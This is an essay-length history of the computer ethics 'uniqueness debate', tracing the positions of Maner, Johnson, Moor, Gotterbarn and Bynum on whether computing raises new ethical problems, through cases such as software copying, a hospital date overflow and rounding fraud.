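# Terrell Ward Bynum on whether computing raises new ethical problems

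## Bynum and the start of the dispute, 1976 to 1984

Computer ethics is the study of ethical questions that computing raises, such as who may look at stored records, who owns a program, and who is responsible when a program fails and causes harm. Since the late 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether computers create new ethical problems or only give old ones a new form. This disagreement, called the uniqueness debate, also concerns whether these problems call for a separate field of study, or even for new ethical theory. Terrell Ward Bynum, an American philosopher born in 1941, took part in the early events as an organiser and editor, and later became the debate's best-known historian.

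Johnson (2001) opened the third edition of *Computer Ethics*, a widely used textbook, with a case about copying software. John lends Mary a software package, and she copies it before giving it back. Both are vaguely aware that software is proprietary, and neither has read the licence very carefully. Did either of them do anything wrong, and if so, what?

Walter Maner, the philosopher who gave computer ethics its name, rejected one answer, that Mary stole the program. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) quoted a Brown University administrator who had called software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting or theft". But copying a file, unlike shoplifting, leaves the owner with the original unchanged, and the copy matches it bit for bit. Maner asked his readers to imagine how things would differ if copying a file automatically destroyed the original.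 He also rejected the photocopier as a precedent, because a photocopy of a photocopy is visibly worse.

Maner still regarded the copying as a kind of crime, so the argument does not excuse Mary. Nor does it show that her act had no precedent. Copyright law already dealt with printers who reproduced somebody else's novel without taking the manuscript, so it recognized that an owner could be wronged without losing possession of anything. It was much less clear whether this applied to copying a program. Elsewhere in the same paper, Maner listed intellectual property among the issues that computing had "radically and permanently altered", a weaker claim than that computing had created them.

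The word "unique" can carry three separate claims in this debate. The first is that the technology has properties no other machine has, and perfect copying is a plausible example. The second is that certain ethical problems would not exist without computing, and that nothing earlier resembles them closely enough to guide our judgment. The third is that studying these problems requires a separate discipline, perhaps with its own theory. None of these claims entails the others. Perfect copying could be technically unprecedented and still raise only the familiar question of what people owe to those whose work they use. Existing theory could resolve a wholly new problem. The number and technical difficulty of the cases might justify a separate discipline even if every case were a version of an old problem, just as medical ethics is a recognised field although a doctor's duty to keep secrets is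 ancient.

Medical ethics belongs to applied ethics, the part of philosophy that applies moral reasoning to a particular practice. Ethical theory gives an account of right and wrong that is meant to hold everywhere. The two theories that matter most for the early debate are utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed and which judges acts by their consequences, and Immanuel Kant's ethics, which judges them by duty. A utilitarian looking at John and Mary would ask what the developer lost (perhaps nothing, if Mary would never have paid), what Mary gained, and what would happen to the software trade if everybody copied. A Kantian would ask whether John broke a promise when he ignored the licence, and whether he could want everyone to treat licences that way. Both can ask these questions without adding to their theories, but they soon need to know what exactly a developer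 owns in a program, which neither theory answers. The philosopher James Moor, in an essay reprinted in Bynum, Maner and Fodor's *Teaching Computer Ethics*, granted that theory supplies the categories for deciding what is ethically relevant, but added that "Applied ethics is not simply ethics applied."

### Maner names a field

In 1976 Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia. According to Bynum's *Computer and Information Ethics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maner noticed that the problems in his course often became more complicated, or changed significantly, when computers were involved. Sometimes computers seemed to create problems that would not have existed without them. Maner concluded that applied ethics needed a new branch alongside medical ethics and business ethics. He considered calling it "information ethics" but settled on "computer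 ethics", which he recalled most people then took for an oxymoron. Neither he nor Bynum names the medical cases that persuaded him, a gap that matters because even one would show what he counted as a new problem at the time.

Before Maner, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had written about the social consequences of computers from the late 1940s, though Maner did not yet know that work. Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International had been collecting examples of computer crime since the mid-1960s, and he led the drafting of the code of conduct that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted in 1973. In 1977 Parker asked professionals from several fields to judge 47 invented cases. In one, a police file clerk routinely gives a company the computerised arrest records of its new employees as a favour. Maner reports that nine of the 33 people who analysed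 this case saw no ethical issue in it. Most participants in the study worked in computing.

A result like that is a good reason to teach ethics to programmers but a weak reason to think that computers create new ethical problems, because a clerk with a filing cabinet could have leaked the same records. Parker had documented misconduct without any general theory of it. Maner went further and held that computing had its own moral subject matter.

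Maner defined the new field as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". A computer aggravates a problem when it makes the same wrong easier or larger, as when an embezzler can move more money with less risk. It transforms a problem when the question itself changes. Maner's later example was the shift from asking "What do I own?" to asking what exactly it is that one owns. It creates a problem only when there was no problem at all before computers. By 1996 Maner no longer believed that merely aggravated problems deserved special status, and the case for the field then rested on the problems that computers transformed or created.

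Maner recalled that he was ready to create a curriculum by the fall of 1977 and soon began to teach one of the first university courses devoted entirely to computer ethics. He designed it mainly for computer science students. In 1978 he published a *Starter Kit* at his own expense for university teachers who wanted to offer similar courses, and he handed it out at workshops and talks. According to *Computer Ethics*, Bynum's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the kit contained model course descriptions for university catalogues, a rationale for offering the course, a list of objectives and some teaching tips. Its discussion topics were privacy and confidentiality, computer crime, computer decisions, technological dependence, and professional codes of ethics.

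Most of those topics have obvious counterparts outside computing, and a sceptic could have taught the whole list without conceding that any of it was new. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Maner took medical ethics as his model and concentrated on applying the theories of Bentham, Mill and Kant. So in the 1970s he wanted a new field that included some new problems, but he was content to work on them with existing theories. He called for new moral values and principles in his writing of the 1990s.

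### Johnson's objection

Deborah Johnson, who later wrote the textbook with John and Mary in it, was Maner's colleague in the philosophy department at Old Dominion. His project interested her, particularly his claim that computers generate wholly new ethical problems, because she did not believe it. They began discussing cases that supposedly involved such problems. Johnson agreed with Maner that computers transform old problems in interesting and important ways, or "give them a new twist", as Bynum puts it in the later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. But she denied that computers had created any problem never seen before.

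Maner and Johnson agreed about much else. Johnson also recommended the applied-ethics approach, with concepts from utilitarianism and Kant, and she thought the subject important enough to write the first major textbook on it, published in 1985. They differed over how much a problem must change before it counts as a different problem, which looks like a narrow question but is hard to settle. Whether it is wrong to copy a program is a new question, because nobody could ask it before programs existed, but it is also a case of a very old question about what we may do with things other people have made. Going through more cases will not decide between Maner and Johnson unless they first agree on how to count problems, and Bynum does not report that they ever discussed this.

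Bynum is also the main source for these conversations between Johnson and Maner, and he wrote about them long afterwards. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000), he says only that Johnson had discussed computer ethics with Maner in the late 1970s. The account of the two colleagues working through cases comes from the later encyclopedia entry. In a 2008 chapter, *Milestones in the History of Information and Computer Ethics*, Bynum put Johnson's textbook and "the Start of the 'Uniqueness Debate'" in the same section heading, which would fit a dispute that began in private and reached print only in 1985. He uses the phrase "new twist" both for what Johnson said at Old Dominion and for what she wrote in that textbook, so he may have been reading her later wording back into the earlier talks.

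Maner and Johnson left little in their own recollections to check Bynum's account against. In a long note in his 1996 paper, Maner described the years from 1976 to 1980 and thanked Bynum by name, but he did not mention Johnson anywhere in the paper. In her foreword to Himma and Tavani's *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* (2008), Johnson dated the field's emergence to the late 1970s and early 1980s. She named books by Joseph Weizenbaum and by Alan Westin and Michael Baker, and credited Bynum with bringing the first philosophical papers together, but did not mention Maner. People leave things out of footnotes and two-page forewords, so these omissions are not evidence against Bynum's account, but they do mean that it rests largely on his word.

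One document survives from the period. Bynum (1982), in *A Discipline in its Infancy*, introduced computer ethics to readers of the *Dallas Morning News*. He cited Maner at Old Dominion and reported that Johnson, by then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, was writing a book, but he mentioned no disagreement between them. A newspaper article may not have had room for it. He wrote that the vast majority of the crimes that computer ethics studies "did not come into existence with computers", since embezzlement, sabotage and fraud had gone on for centuries. This fits Johnson's position. He also reported Maner's worry that secret codes were becoming so effective that we might have to ask whether anyone has the right to bury the truth so well that it can never be known again. This is probably the closest thing to a "created" problem that anyone attributed to Maner at the time, though a sceptic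 could answer that people have always burned letters and taken secrets to the grave.

### Bynum as organiser and editor

Before he took up computer ethics, Bynum had trained in chemistry and philosophy, translated the logician Gottlob Frege, and founded *Metaphilosophy*, a journal about the nature and methods of philosophy, which he edited until 1993. He also ran national conferences on the teaching of philosophy. In 1978 he attended one of Maner's workshops and came away persuaded. According to Bynum, he developed curriculum materials and a university course the next year, and in the early 1980s he gave talks and workshops on computer ethics across the United States.

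Bynum also published Maner's *Starter Kit* as a monograph in 1980, through Helvetia Press, a small firm he had set up with his wife to circulate teaching materials. In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bynum recalls that most philosophers and computer scientists then considered the field unimportant. He cites Maner's 1996 paper for this, so the two accounts are not independent. Maner wrote there that they could interest neither philosophers nor computer scientists, and that they survived as "an underground movement" within the American Association of Philosophy Teachers, which Bynum had helped to found. The 1982 newspaper article gives their account some support. Nationwide, Bynum could point only to courses at Dartmouth and the Illinois Institute of Technology, the work at Rensselaer and Old Dominion, and "a handful of others".

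In 1983 Bynum launched an essay competition in his journal, *Metaphilosophy*, with a first prize of $500, to stir up interest in computer ethics and fill a special issue. Moor won, and his essay led the issue, which appeared in October 1985. By Bynum's account, the issue quickly outsold every other in the journal's history.

In August 1991 Bynum and Maner brought four hundred people, from 32 American states and seven other countries, to Southern Connecticut State University for the National Conference on Computing and Values. In 1995 Bynum and Simon Rogerson of De Montfort University in England organised ETHICOMP95, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes as the first computer ethics conference in Europe. It drew people from fourteen countries, and further ETHICOMP conferences followed about every eighteen months. In a keynote address at ETHICOMP95, Maner defended the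 claim that Johnson had disputed at Old Dominion. Johnson gave a keynote at the 1999 meeting in Rome.

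## Moor, Johnson and Gotterbarn define the field, 1985 to 1994

Moor's prize essay, *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), defined computer ethics as analyzing the nature and social impact of computer technology, and formulating and justifying policies for its ethical use. These policies can be one person's rules or laws for a whole society. The definition did not depend on who was right in the Old Dominion debate over whether computing raises new ethical problems.

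Moor first asked what makes computers different from other machines. His answer was logical malleability, which means that people can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. They can change the steps the machine goes through, and they can let its internal states stand for whatever they like, such as numbers, words or votes. Moor therefore rejected the popular idea of the computer as a big calculator, which might lead a university to put scientific work ahead of word processing for no good reason. He also ruled out price and abundance as the distinguishing features, because pencils are cheap and abundant too, and size and speed, because small, fast can openers are better than the old ones but not revolutionary.

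Moor argued that because computers are malleable, people can adapt them to almost any task and so will use them almost everywhere. Wide use will in time transform institutions, in the sense of changing the basic nature or purpose of their activities. People will then have no rules for what they can now do, or only rules that seem inadequate, which Moor called a policy vacuum. Often they will also be in a conceptual muddle, unsure how to classify something and so unsure which rules apply. Moor took such vacuums and muddles to be the marks of a basic problem in computer ethics, and he concluded that the field had great practical importance.

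Moor based the middle of this argument on the Industrial Revolution. Inventors introduced and tested machines in a few trades in the late eighteenth century, but factories did not change cities, labour and health services until the nineteenth. Moor guessed that computers would follow the same course and were just entering the second stage by 1985. He thought a change in the questions people ask would be the sign of this stage. In the 1984 presidential election, American television networks projected the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Moor wrote that the question had changed from how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election to what a fair election is.

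That question is much older than computers, and the networks themselves chose to announce a winner early. Computers helped make the early announcement possible, which gave people a practical reason to reopen the question. If no accepted rule covered such projections, there was a policy vacuum, but that did not make the problem new in the sense Maner needed.

Moor knew that some readers would not share his forecast, so he added an argument that did not depend on it. He argued that most of what a computer does is invisible to the people who rely on it. One programmer had a bank's computer take the fractions of a cent left over from rounding interest and deposit them in his own account. American Airlines promoted a reservation service, SABRE, that sometimes suggested the company's own flights when better ones were available. Other calculations are too long for anyone to check, and Moor asked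 how far the military should trust them when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### The program and the burglar

Moor's main example of a conceptual muddle was the protection of computer programs. Suppose a company writes a payroll program, and a rival studies it and writes different code that calculates pay by the same method. If a program is the expression of an idea, like the text of a novel, copyright is the natural protection, and the rival has probably copied nothing. If it is a process, like a way of treating rubber, patent law is, and the rival may have infringed it. If it is more like an idea or an algorithm, nobody owns it and the rival has done nothing wrong. A utilitarian or a Kantian cannot judge the rival without first deciding what the rival took. Moor added that this decision partly fixes the facts, since it determines when two programs count as the same program.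 Even then a policy does not follow, because one can still ask why anybody should protect intellectual property.

He also asked whether the machine-readable version of a program is a copy of the human-readable version. In a later paper, *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* (1998), Moor recalled that an attempt to copyright piano rolls had failed early in the twentieth century because people could not read them. Programmers met the same obstacle in the 1960s, when they submitted printouts for copyright but wanted to protect the programs on their machines. Copyright eventually covered the machine-readable versions as well. Moor told this story to show that computers had changed the concept of copyright, although the piano roll case also shows that this particular muddle is older than the computer.

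Moor contrasted the bank programmer's theft with that of a burglar who steals office equipment that happens to include computers. The burglary is legally and ethically wrong, everybody knows which rule applies, and the computers are incidental, so Moor left such cases to general law and ethics. The programmer's theft was also "an ordinary case of stealing", he wrote, but it belonged to computer ethics because it depended on the computer and raised the question of how best to detect and prevent it. Moor's field could therefore include acts that nobody doubted were wrong, and a problem did not have to be morally new to belong to it.

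Moor claimed that computers raise "some special ethical issues" and that computer ethics is "a discipline in its own right". He also insisted that the field depends on general ethics and science, since many ethical disputes turn out to be disagreements about facts. Maner later cited Moor in support of his own position, but "special" is a weaker word than "unique", and Moor explicitly discussed uniqueness only in the 1998 paper.

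Moor comes closer to Maner at one point in the 1985 essay, where he wrote that "new values emerge" as computers give people new possibilities for acting. His example was creating software, which had acquired a value it lacked a few decades before. But this is a new thing to value, and people could explain its worth by the skill and usefulness they already valued. Geoffrey Brown (1991), in *Is There an Ethics of Computing?*, argued that totally new values could never be justified, because any reason for adopting one would itself be an existing value.

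Brown, who worked for a technology company in Leeds, accepted that computing brings new concepts. His example was "entering" a computer system without permission. A hacker who guesses a password does not climb into anything, and sending the electrical impulses is more like shouting from outside a building and making the air inside vibrate. Earlier law had no offence of unauthorised entry in this sense because nobody had the concept. Brown concluded that our moral universe grows without changing its nature. On his account, conceptual muddles as real as any that Moor described can arise, and people can clear them up without adding to ethical theory.

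### Johnson's new versions of old problems

Johnson's textbook came out the same year as Moor's essay and grew out of teaching modules she had prepared with a grant at Rensselaer. The computer scientist Keith Miller, in a paper that Bynum and colleagues reprinted, described it as a concise book of about a hundred pages. The book explained ethical theory and professional ethics, then applied them to liability for faulty programs, privacy, power and the ownership of programs. On the first page, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, Johnson wrote that computers "pose new versions of standard moral problems and moral dilemmas". She added that they make the old problems worse, "forcing us to apply ordinary moral norms in uncharted realms".

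Johnson granted much of what Moor meant by a policy vacuum when she wrote of "uncharted realms", because the realms would not be uncharted if people could apply ordinary norms to them without further thought. Both thought that computers call for hard ethical work, and both relied on general ethical theory to do it without asking for a new theory.

Johnson and Moor disagreed about what makes these problems hard. On Johnson's definition, we already know what kind of problem we have, such as one about property or privacy, and must work out what the familiar norm requires in strange circumstances. Moor thought that in the basic cases we do not yet know the kind of problem, so we must also find the right norm. In the case of the payroll program, a follower of Johnson would ask what respect for property requires of the rival, while Moor would first ask whether the program is property.

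Even this difference is easy to exaggerate. According to *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*, the special issue that opened with Moor's essay also contained Johnson's article "Should Computer Programs Be Owned?", so she did not take ownership for granted either. The same problem can also fit both definitions, since hers classifies a problem by the older problems it resembles and Moor's by what people lack when it arises. In his introduction to the reader *Computer Ethics*, John Weckert (2007) combined the two, writing that computers raise old questions in new ways and in doing so often create Moor's policy vacuums.

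Moor's essay could not settle the uniqueness debate because it allows two readings of the policy vacuum. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, traced the debate to these readings. A radical reader takes the vacuum to show that computing's ethical problems are absolutely unique, while a conservative reader takes it to show only that familiar norms need extending. Johnson restated the conservative position in the 1994 second edition of her book, where she called the issues new species of old moral issues.

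### Gotterbarn's professional ethics

Donald Gotterbarn, who taught software engineering at East Tennessee State University, thought that computer ethics had become too broad to make sense. In *Computer Ethics: Responsibility Regained*, a 1991 article that Floridi and Sanders quote, he proposed narrowing it to actions "within the horizon of control of the individual moral computer professional". He counted anyone involved in designing and developing computer systems as a computing professional. His position, which became known as the professional-ethics view, makes computer ethics a matter of those people's conduct and standards.

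Part of Gotterbarn's complaint was that Donn Parker had studied invented cases without a concept of computer ethics to guide him, and then treated the spread of opinions as proof that there was no such thing as computer ethics. In *The Use and Abuse of Computer Ethics* (1992), Gotterbarn added that Parker's new edition kept only the cases on which people had disagreed most. Gotterbarn thought that professionals were in fact converging on ethical standards.

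The 1992 paper began as a commentary on an address Bynum gave at the 1991 conference. Bynum had recommended that every computing teacher discuss current cases from newspapers and television, which he called "pop" computer ethics, and that every programme also use case studies and require a full course. Gotterbarn thought the news stories did harm because any bad news involving a computer qualified for discussion, so students got no clear idea of the subject. A student programming a library's computer could not see what a failing nuclear reactor had to do with that work. Teachers also liked dilemmas with no good solution, from which students learned that thinking about ethics was a waste of time.

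One such dilemma concerns a programmer whose mother will die painfully without an expensive medicine that the programmer can afford only by committing computer fraud. Gotterbarn replied that the case raises questions about families and the price of medicines, but hardly any about computing. He compared calling it computer ethics to treating a killing as a matter for legal ethics because the weapon was a law book. Moor made the same point with his example of the burglar, but Gotterbarn used it to define the field much more narrowly.

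He preferred a less dramatic example. A team is developing a system to measure how long ambulance trips take, so that planners can redraw the service districts and get patients to hospital sooner. While testing a prototype, the developers find many trips with no time recorded. Most of these turn out to be the most important trips, those with critically ill or injured patients, because the paramedic was too busy to write anything down. A programmer who treats the blanks as a nuisance could help produce districts that poorly serve the people in greatest danger, even though nobody in the story is wicked or faces a dilemma. Seeing this problem and finding an alternative takes technical knowledge.

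Gotterbarn therefore thought that philosophers were not specially qualified to teach the subject. He argued that ethical theories conflict mainly over why an act is right and seldom over what to do. A software engineer who tests a product properly does the right thing whether the motive is duty or concern for the results. A few hours' reading about utilitarianism and Kant would provide enough theory, and the rest should come from professional standards and comparing similar cases.

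Gotterbarn's account depends little on whether computing raises unique ethical problems. The ambulance programmer needs to know what to do about the missing times, whether or not anybody has faced a comparable problem before. The moral rules that Gotterbarn listed, such as "don't deceive", "keep promises" and "don't kill", are old, and he wrote that the skills he wanted to teach required no new theories. This puts him closer to Johnson than to Maner, but he could have agreed with Maner that computing raises many new problems without changing his course. He addressed uniqueness itself in a 1997 paper with Simon Rogerson. He was also wary of teaching ethics separately, because a single course with a special professor would suggest that ethics and computing were distinct.

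Gotterbarn also helped write the standards that he wanted students to learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he served on the committee that prepared the code of ethics the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted in 1992. He later headed the joint task force behind the Software Engineering Code of Ethics, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted in 1999.

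### Indoctrination, and everybody else

Gotterbarn's paper on an advanced course for computing students listed six goals, the first of which was "student socialization into professional norms". Maner found this goal repugnant, however reasonable the norms might be. He compared it to a college course on human sexual relationships that aimed to socialise students into "high standards" of sexual conduct by discrediting anyone who fell short. Most people would see that such a course was political rather than academic. Maner thought it was right to teach future engineers what responsible conduct means, but wrong to train them to behave like responsible professionals.

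C. Dianne Martin and Hilary Holz had made a similar objection in their commentary on Bynum's 1991 address, which Bynum and colleagues published. Gotterbarn had written that playing down philosophical theory avoids drawing attention to philosophers' apparent disagreement. Martin and Holz saw two disturbing assumptions behind this: that computing students cannot cope with philosophy, and that there are right answers which the teacher should instil. To counter the first, they could cite their experience at George Washington University, where freshmen had handled ethical frameworks capably and often enthusiastically.

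The charge of indoctrination fits Gotterbarn's stated goal better than it fits his teaching. In his seminar the students played employees of a consulting company building an information service. He privately told team leaders to hide extra functions in the code, one of which displayed IBM's share price four dollars too low for an hour every Thursday. Once, a student refused and told others, and Gotterbarn "fired" her in front of the class, as they had arranged. The leaders who had complied disliked having their guilt pointed out, and a long discussion followed about what one owes an employer and a client. This is hardly rote learning, but it assumes that the profession's standards are sound. A student who has learned only to reason from those standards will be poorly prepared to notice when one of them is wrong.

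Floridi and Sanders raised the same worry about uncritical teaching, and attributed to Gotterbarn the view that computer ethics should "indoctrinate" students in a set of values. Gotterbarn did use the word, but he was surveying the aims that ethics courses had had. However, he then used the list of aims to show what pop ethics failed to achieve.

Their more damaging objection is that Gotterbarn's definition is too narrow. Privacy, security, intellectual property and access to computers affect everybody in a modern society, so a field confined to professionals leaves out most of the people affected. Gotterbarn's supporters could reply that every citizen is now a kind of computing professional, but Floridi and Sanders observed that the word "professional" would then mean nothing. Martin and Holz had already noted in 1991 that computers were too widespread for the line between specialists and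 other users to matter much. John and Mary, for example, did not design or develop anything, so on the narrow definition their copied program raises no question in computer ethics.

Gotterbarn seems willing to accept this. He thought that large questions, such as whether to sell computers to nations that support terrorism, belonged in courses on politics or social science. That is a sensible way to plan a crowded degree, but as a definition of the field it leaves Moor's social policies to other fields. Gotterbarn did not always present it as a definition. In the paper on his course, he acknowledged that a study of the ethical implications of computer technology in general would need a teacher trained in ethical argument, and said that he was describing something narrower to meet the needs of computing students. Weckert wrote in 2007 that the professional emphasis had never become the focus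 of computer ethics, though it remained an important part.

Gotterbarn softened this view in one respect in his later work. In *Informatics and Professional Responsibility* (2001), he blamed many problems in software development on a narrow understanding of professional responsibility, and proposed a broader idea he called positive responsibility. Floridi and Sanders describe this paper as less radical than those of the early 1990s, and Gotterbarn returned to the idea in a 2008 note, *Once More Unto the Breach*. The change makes software developers responsible for more, but it still doesn't cover Mary, who is not a software developer.

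## Maner's case for unique problems and the replies, 1995 to 2007

Maner turned his ETHICOMP95 keynote into the 1996 paper on unique problems and published a shorter revision, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, in 1999. In both he argued that programmers' need for moral education could not justify an academic field, and that a lasting field needed a subject matter that other branches of applied ethics did not share.

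Maner described two ways in which computing might justify a separate field of ethics. On the weaker view, computers transform certain ethical issues so much that they deserve separate study in their altered form. On the stronger view, computers can create entirely new ethical issues that do not come up anywhere else. Maner thought the weaker view was enough to justify the field, but he spent most of both papers on the stronger one without explaining why he had taken on the harder task.

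He also ranked six reasons for studying computer ethics, from weakest to strongest: studying it makes people behave responsibly, it helps them avoid abuses and disasters, computing keeps producing policy vacuums, computing permanently transforms some ethical issues, computing creates others, and these issues are numerous and coherent enough to define a new field. Maner set out to show that computing creates new issues, and admitted that nobody had yet established the strongest reason. In 1996 he wrote that "after fifteen years" the field still lacked a critical mass of core issues. In the 1999 version of that sentence, he changed only "fifteen" to "twenty".

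### The missing analogy

Maner called an issue unique if computing played a primary and essential part in it, if it exploited some unique property of computing, and if it would not have arisen without computing. Maner loosened the last condition by also accepting issues that would have arisen anyway, though not in their "present, highly altered form", so an example could count as "unique" while supporting only the weaker view.

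To show that computing was essential to a problem, Maner argued that the problem had no satisfactory analogy outside computing. When we meet an unfamiliar case, we usually look for a similar, familiar one and apply our moral judgment of it to the new case. Maner concluded that if no comparison works, we have to discover new moral values and formulate new moral principles.

Maner counted an analogy as satisfactory only if it involved a machine other than a computer and let people transfer their moral intuitions readily. It is hard to see why the analogy has to involve a machine. Much of what we think about software and e-mail comes from our experience of books, letters and conversations, and these comparisons can guide us well. Excluding them made it easier for a computing problem to look unprecedented.

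### The hospital's calendar

The first of Maner's eight examples was a computer failure at a hospital in Washington, D.C., on September 19, 1989. The system tracked the date by counting the days since January 1, 1900, and stored the count in a 16-bit word, a unit of memory holding sixteen binary digits. Sixteen bits can form 65,536 patterns. If half of these represent negative numbers, the largest possible number is 32,767. On September 19 the count reached 32,768 and overflowed. The whole system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long period.

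Maner compared the counter to a car's odometer, which returns to zero when it passes its limit. He found the analogy unsatisfactory because the car keeps running, whereas one corrupted word can crash an entire computer. In the 1996 version he had also considered mechanical adding machines, which overflow in the same way, but objected that an adding machine is itself a primitive computer. He conceded there that if the adding machine counted as an analogy, the case would show only that computing had radically altered an existing problem.

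Maner said he needed, but did not have, a non-computer machine that fails as catastrophically as a computer. A helicopter seems to qualify. If the nut holding its main rotor comes off, the helicopter falls, even if every other part is sound. Our moral intuitions about helicopters also transfer easily to computers. Designers should avoid relying on a single part if they can, mechanics should inspect any such part, and whoever depends on the machine should plan for its failure.

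Maner also never said what ethical question the overflow raised. Somebody may have been careless, since anyone who knew how the counter worked could have calculated the day it would fail. The same sixteen bits would have lasted until June 2079 if the programmers had not set aside half the patterns for negative numbers. We might ask whether the supplier warned the hospital, whether the hospital had paper procedures ready, and who should pay if a patient came to harm, but these are familiar questions about negligence. Maner gave no reason to think that this new kind of malfunction raised a new kind of ethical problem.

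### Half a cent a month

The bank example is more promising, because somebody in it does something wrong. A programmer makes a bank's computers move half a cent each month from each of 100,000 accounts into the programmer's own. This brings in $6,000 a year and costs each customer six cents a year. Maner pointed out that the transfers cost almost nothing to make, that the scheme runs by itself once it is in place, and that nobody loses anything they much care about. He wrote, "We seem to have invented a kind of stealing that requires no taking," then qualified this to mean no taking of anything of significant value.

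Little of the point remains after the correction, since six cents taken without permission is still taken. Maner had introduced the example in 1996 with a story about a hungry subway passenger who asks everyone in the carriage for a very thin slice of their salami. Unlike the programmer, the passenger asks permission and lets the others say how thin a slice has to be before it stops mattering to them.

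The 1996 paper also contained a better analogy, which Maner dropped from the revision. A heating-oil distributor could cheat every customer of one cup of oil per delivery. Maner replied that the distributor might have too few customers, and would have to buy and maintain very sensitive meters. These are reasons why the fraud would make less money, but they don't make it less wrong. We judge the distributor and the programmer in the same way and on the same grounds, as Maner's test required of an analogy. Coin clippers, who shaved a little silver from the edge of each coin they handled, are an even older precedent, though Maner's test would exclude them because they used hardly any machinery.

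In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor had already called the rounding theft ordinary stealing. If anything, his case is the stranger of the two, since it is less obvious that the leftover fractions of a cent belonged to the customers.

Automation makes a kind of fraud profitable that once wasn't worth the trouble. Maner quoted Donn Parker's observation that the victims of such schemes usually lose too little to put much effort into solving the case. This creates a difficulty for banks and the police, but computers have only aggravated an old problem, and Maner had stopped claiming special status for such cases.

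### Duties and consequences

Some of Maner's other examples support his case better. One concerns Alan Groverman, a sports fan who had been unable to move his limbs since birth and wanted a computer to keep track of football statistics. Maner argued that we have a duty to make computers usable for people like Groverman, such as by adding a head-controlled pointer, and that this duty is so compelling because computers are so easy to adapt. Nobody has a comparable duty to make bicycles usable for everyone. The duty does look new, but it follows from the old principle that we should help others when we can easily do so, together with the new fact that computers are easy to adapt.

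Only one of Maner's examples directly challenges an ethical theory. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had observed that changing a single bit of a program, the smallest possible change, can have drastic consequences. A missing hyphen in a guidance program forced controllers to destroy a Venus probe worth $18.5 million. Maner inferred that computers pose a special difficulty for utilitarians, who must predict the results of actions. They do, but only in applying the theory. A utilitarian who cannot rule out a disaster can still weigh its likelihood against the cost of more testing. The difficulty also would not trouble a Kantian, so it gives no general reason to look for new principles.

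Elsewhere Maner himself claimed only that computers had transformed an old problem. He worried that records stored in obsolete computer formats would become unreadable and deprive later generations of their history, but he granted that there was "nothing unique about this issue", since people have always burned libraries and lost languages.

### Moor's answer

Moor addressed the question in a keynote at ETHICOMP96 in Madrid, published in 1998. Moor argued that whether the subject matter of computer ethics is unique depends on what "subject matter" means. If it means computing technology, it is unique, because computers have unique properties, above all their logical malleability. If it means the occasional occurrence of novel ethical issues, it is not unique, because they occur in other fields too. Medical technology, for example, forced people to decide what to do about brain-dead patients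 and what counts as life. If it means the overall range, depth and novelty of the issues a technology generates, it is unique, since Moor believed that no other technology had matched computing in this respect or would.

This also answers a puzzle that Maner borrowed from Gotterbarn to close his 1996 paper. The printing press, the locomotive and the tractor all changed society, but nobody teaches printing-press ethics or tractor ethics, so why should there be computer ethics? Moor thought there was "no mystery" about why computer ethics is prominent while locomotive ethics and toaster ethics are not, because computers affect so many kinds of activity. His argument is stronger than Maner's in one way, because it would hold even if every problem in the field had a precedent. Its weakness is that it makes uniqueness a matter of degree and depends partly on a forecast about technologies that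 do not yet exist.

Moor also differed from Maner about values. He rejected "Routine Ethics", the view that we can simply apply established norms to computing, but he did not think that the policy vacuums computing can create call for new basic values. He argued that almost all people value life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security, and that taking an ethical point of view means respecting these values in others. He illustrated this with six policies that a website might follow, ranging from destroying information on a visitor's hard disk to letting visitors accept or refuse cookies, the small files in which a site records their preferences. People may disagree about how to rank the policies in between, but nobody who respects others would defend destroying the information, even if no law or custom yet covered websites.

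### Johnson's new species

Johnson tried to do justice to both sides with her 1994 metaphor of new species. In a passage that Moor quoted, she explained that a new species has characteristics that no other species has, but shares its fundamental characteristics with every member of its genus. On her account, software ownership is a new species of the genus property.

Johnson developed the account in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (1999), an excerpt from the 2001 edition of her textbook. She spent much of the essay criticising routine ethics, which she called the traditionalist account, though she is easily mistaken for a defender of it. It holds that we fill policy vacuums by extending existing norms to computers, so that we treat an e-mail like a letter or a break-in to a computer like a break-in to an office. Johnson agreed that people often do this and that it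 makes sense to use what we already know. But she objected that the traditionalist account makes the process sound mechanical and so hides the decisions within it. When lawmakers had to decide what kind of thing a program was, there was no existing correct answer, and their decisions about how to treat software partly made it what it is.

She also objected on moral grounds that if we always apply old arrangements to a new technology, we assume those arrangements were ideal. Many people in early computing saw that everyone could have a copy of a program without the owner losing the original, and they hoped for something better than ordinary property. A society that automatically extends its property law to software never considers whether those people were right.

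Johnson argues that the species is new because technology changes the "instrumentation" of human action, meaning the physical events that make up an act. Often this change does not matter morally. Writing a paper may involve moving a pencil, the levers of a typewriter or electrical impulses in a chip, but the result is a text in each case. But somebody who buys groceries from a computerised shop also creates a lasting record, which the shop can combine with others to build a profile of the customer. E-mail preserves words that would vanish in conversation unless someone made an effort to keep them, and deleting them takes effort. A person alone in a room can now disrupt thousands of lives by pressing a few keys to release a virus. Ethicists had usually taken the physical side of action for granted, so they based their norms on a world in which buying and talking left few traces.

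Johnson's account explains much better than Maner's examples how a technical property can become morally important. It does not make computing unique, and Johnson did not claim that it did, since guns, aeroplanes and organ transplants also changed what people can do by moving their bodies. She also separated acts that computers make possible from those they only make easier, such as keeping detailed records, which a shop could always have done at great expense.

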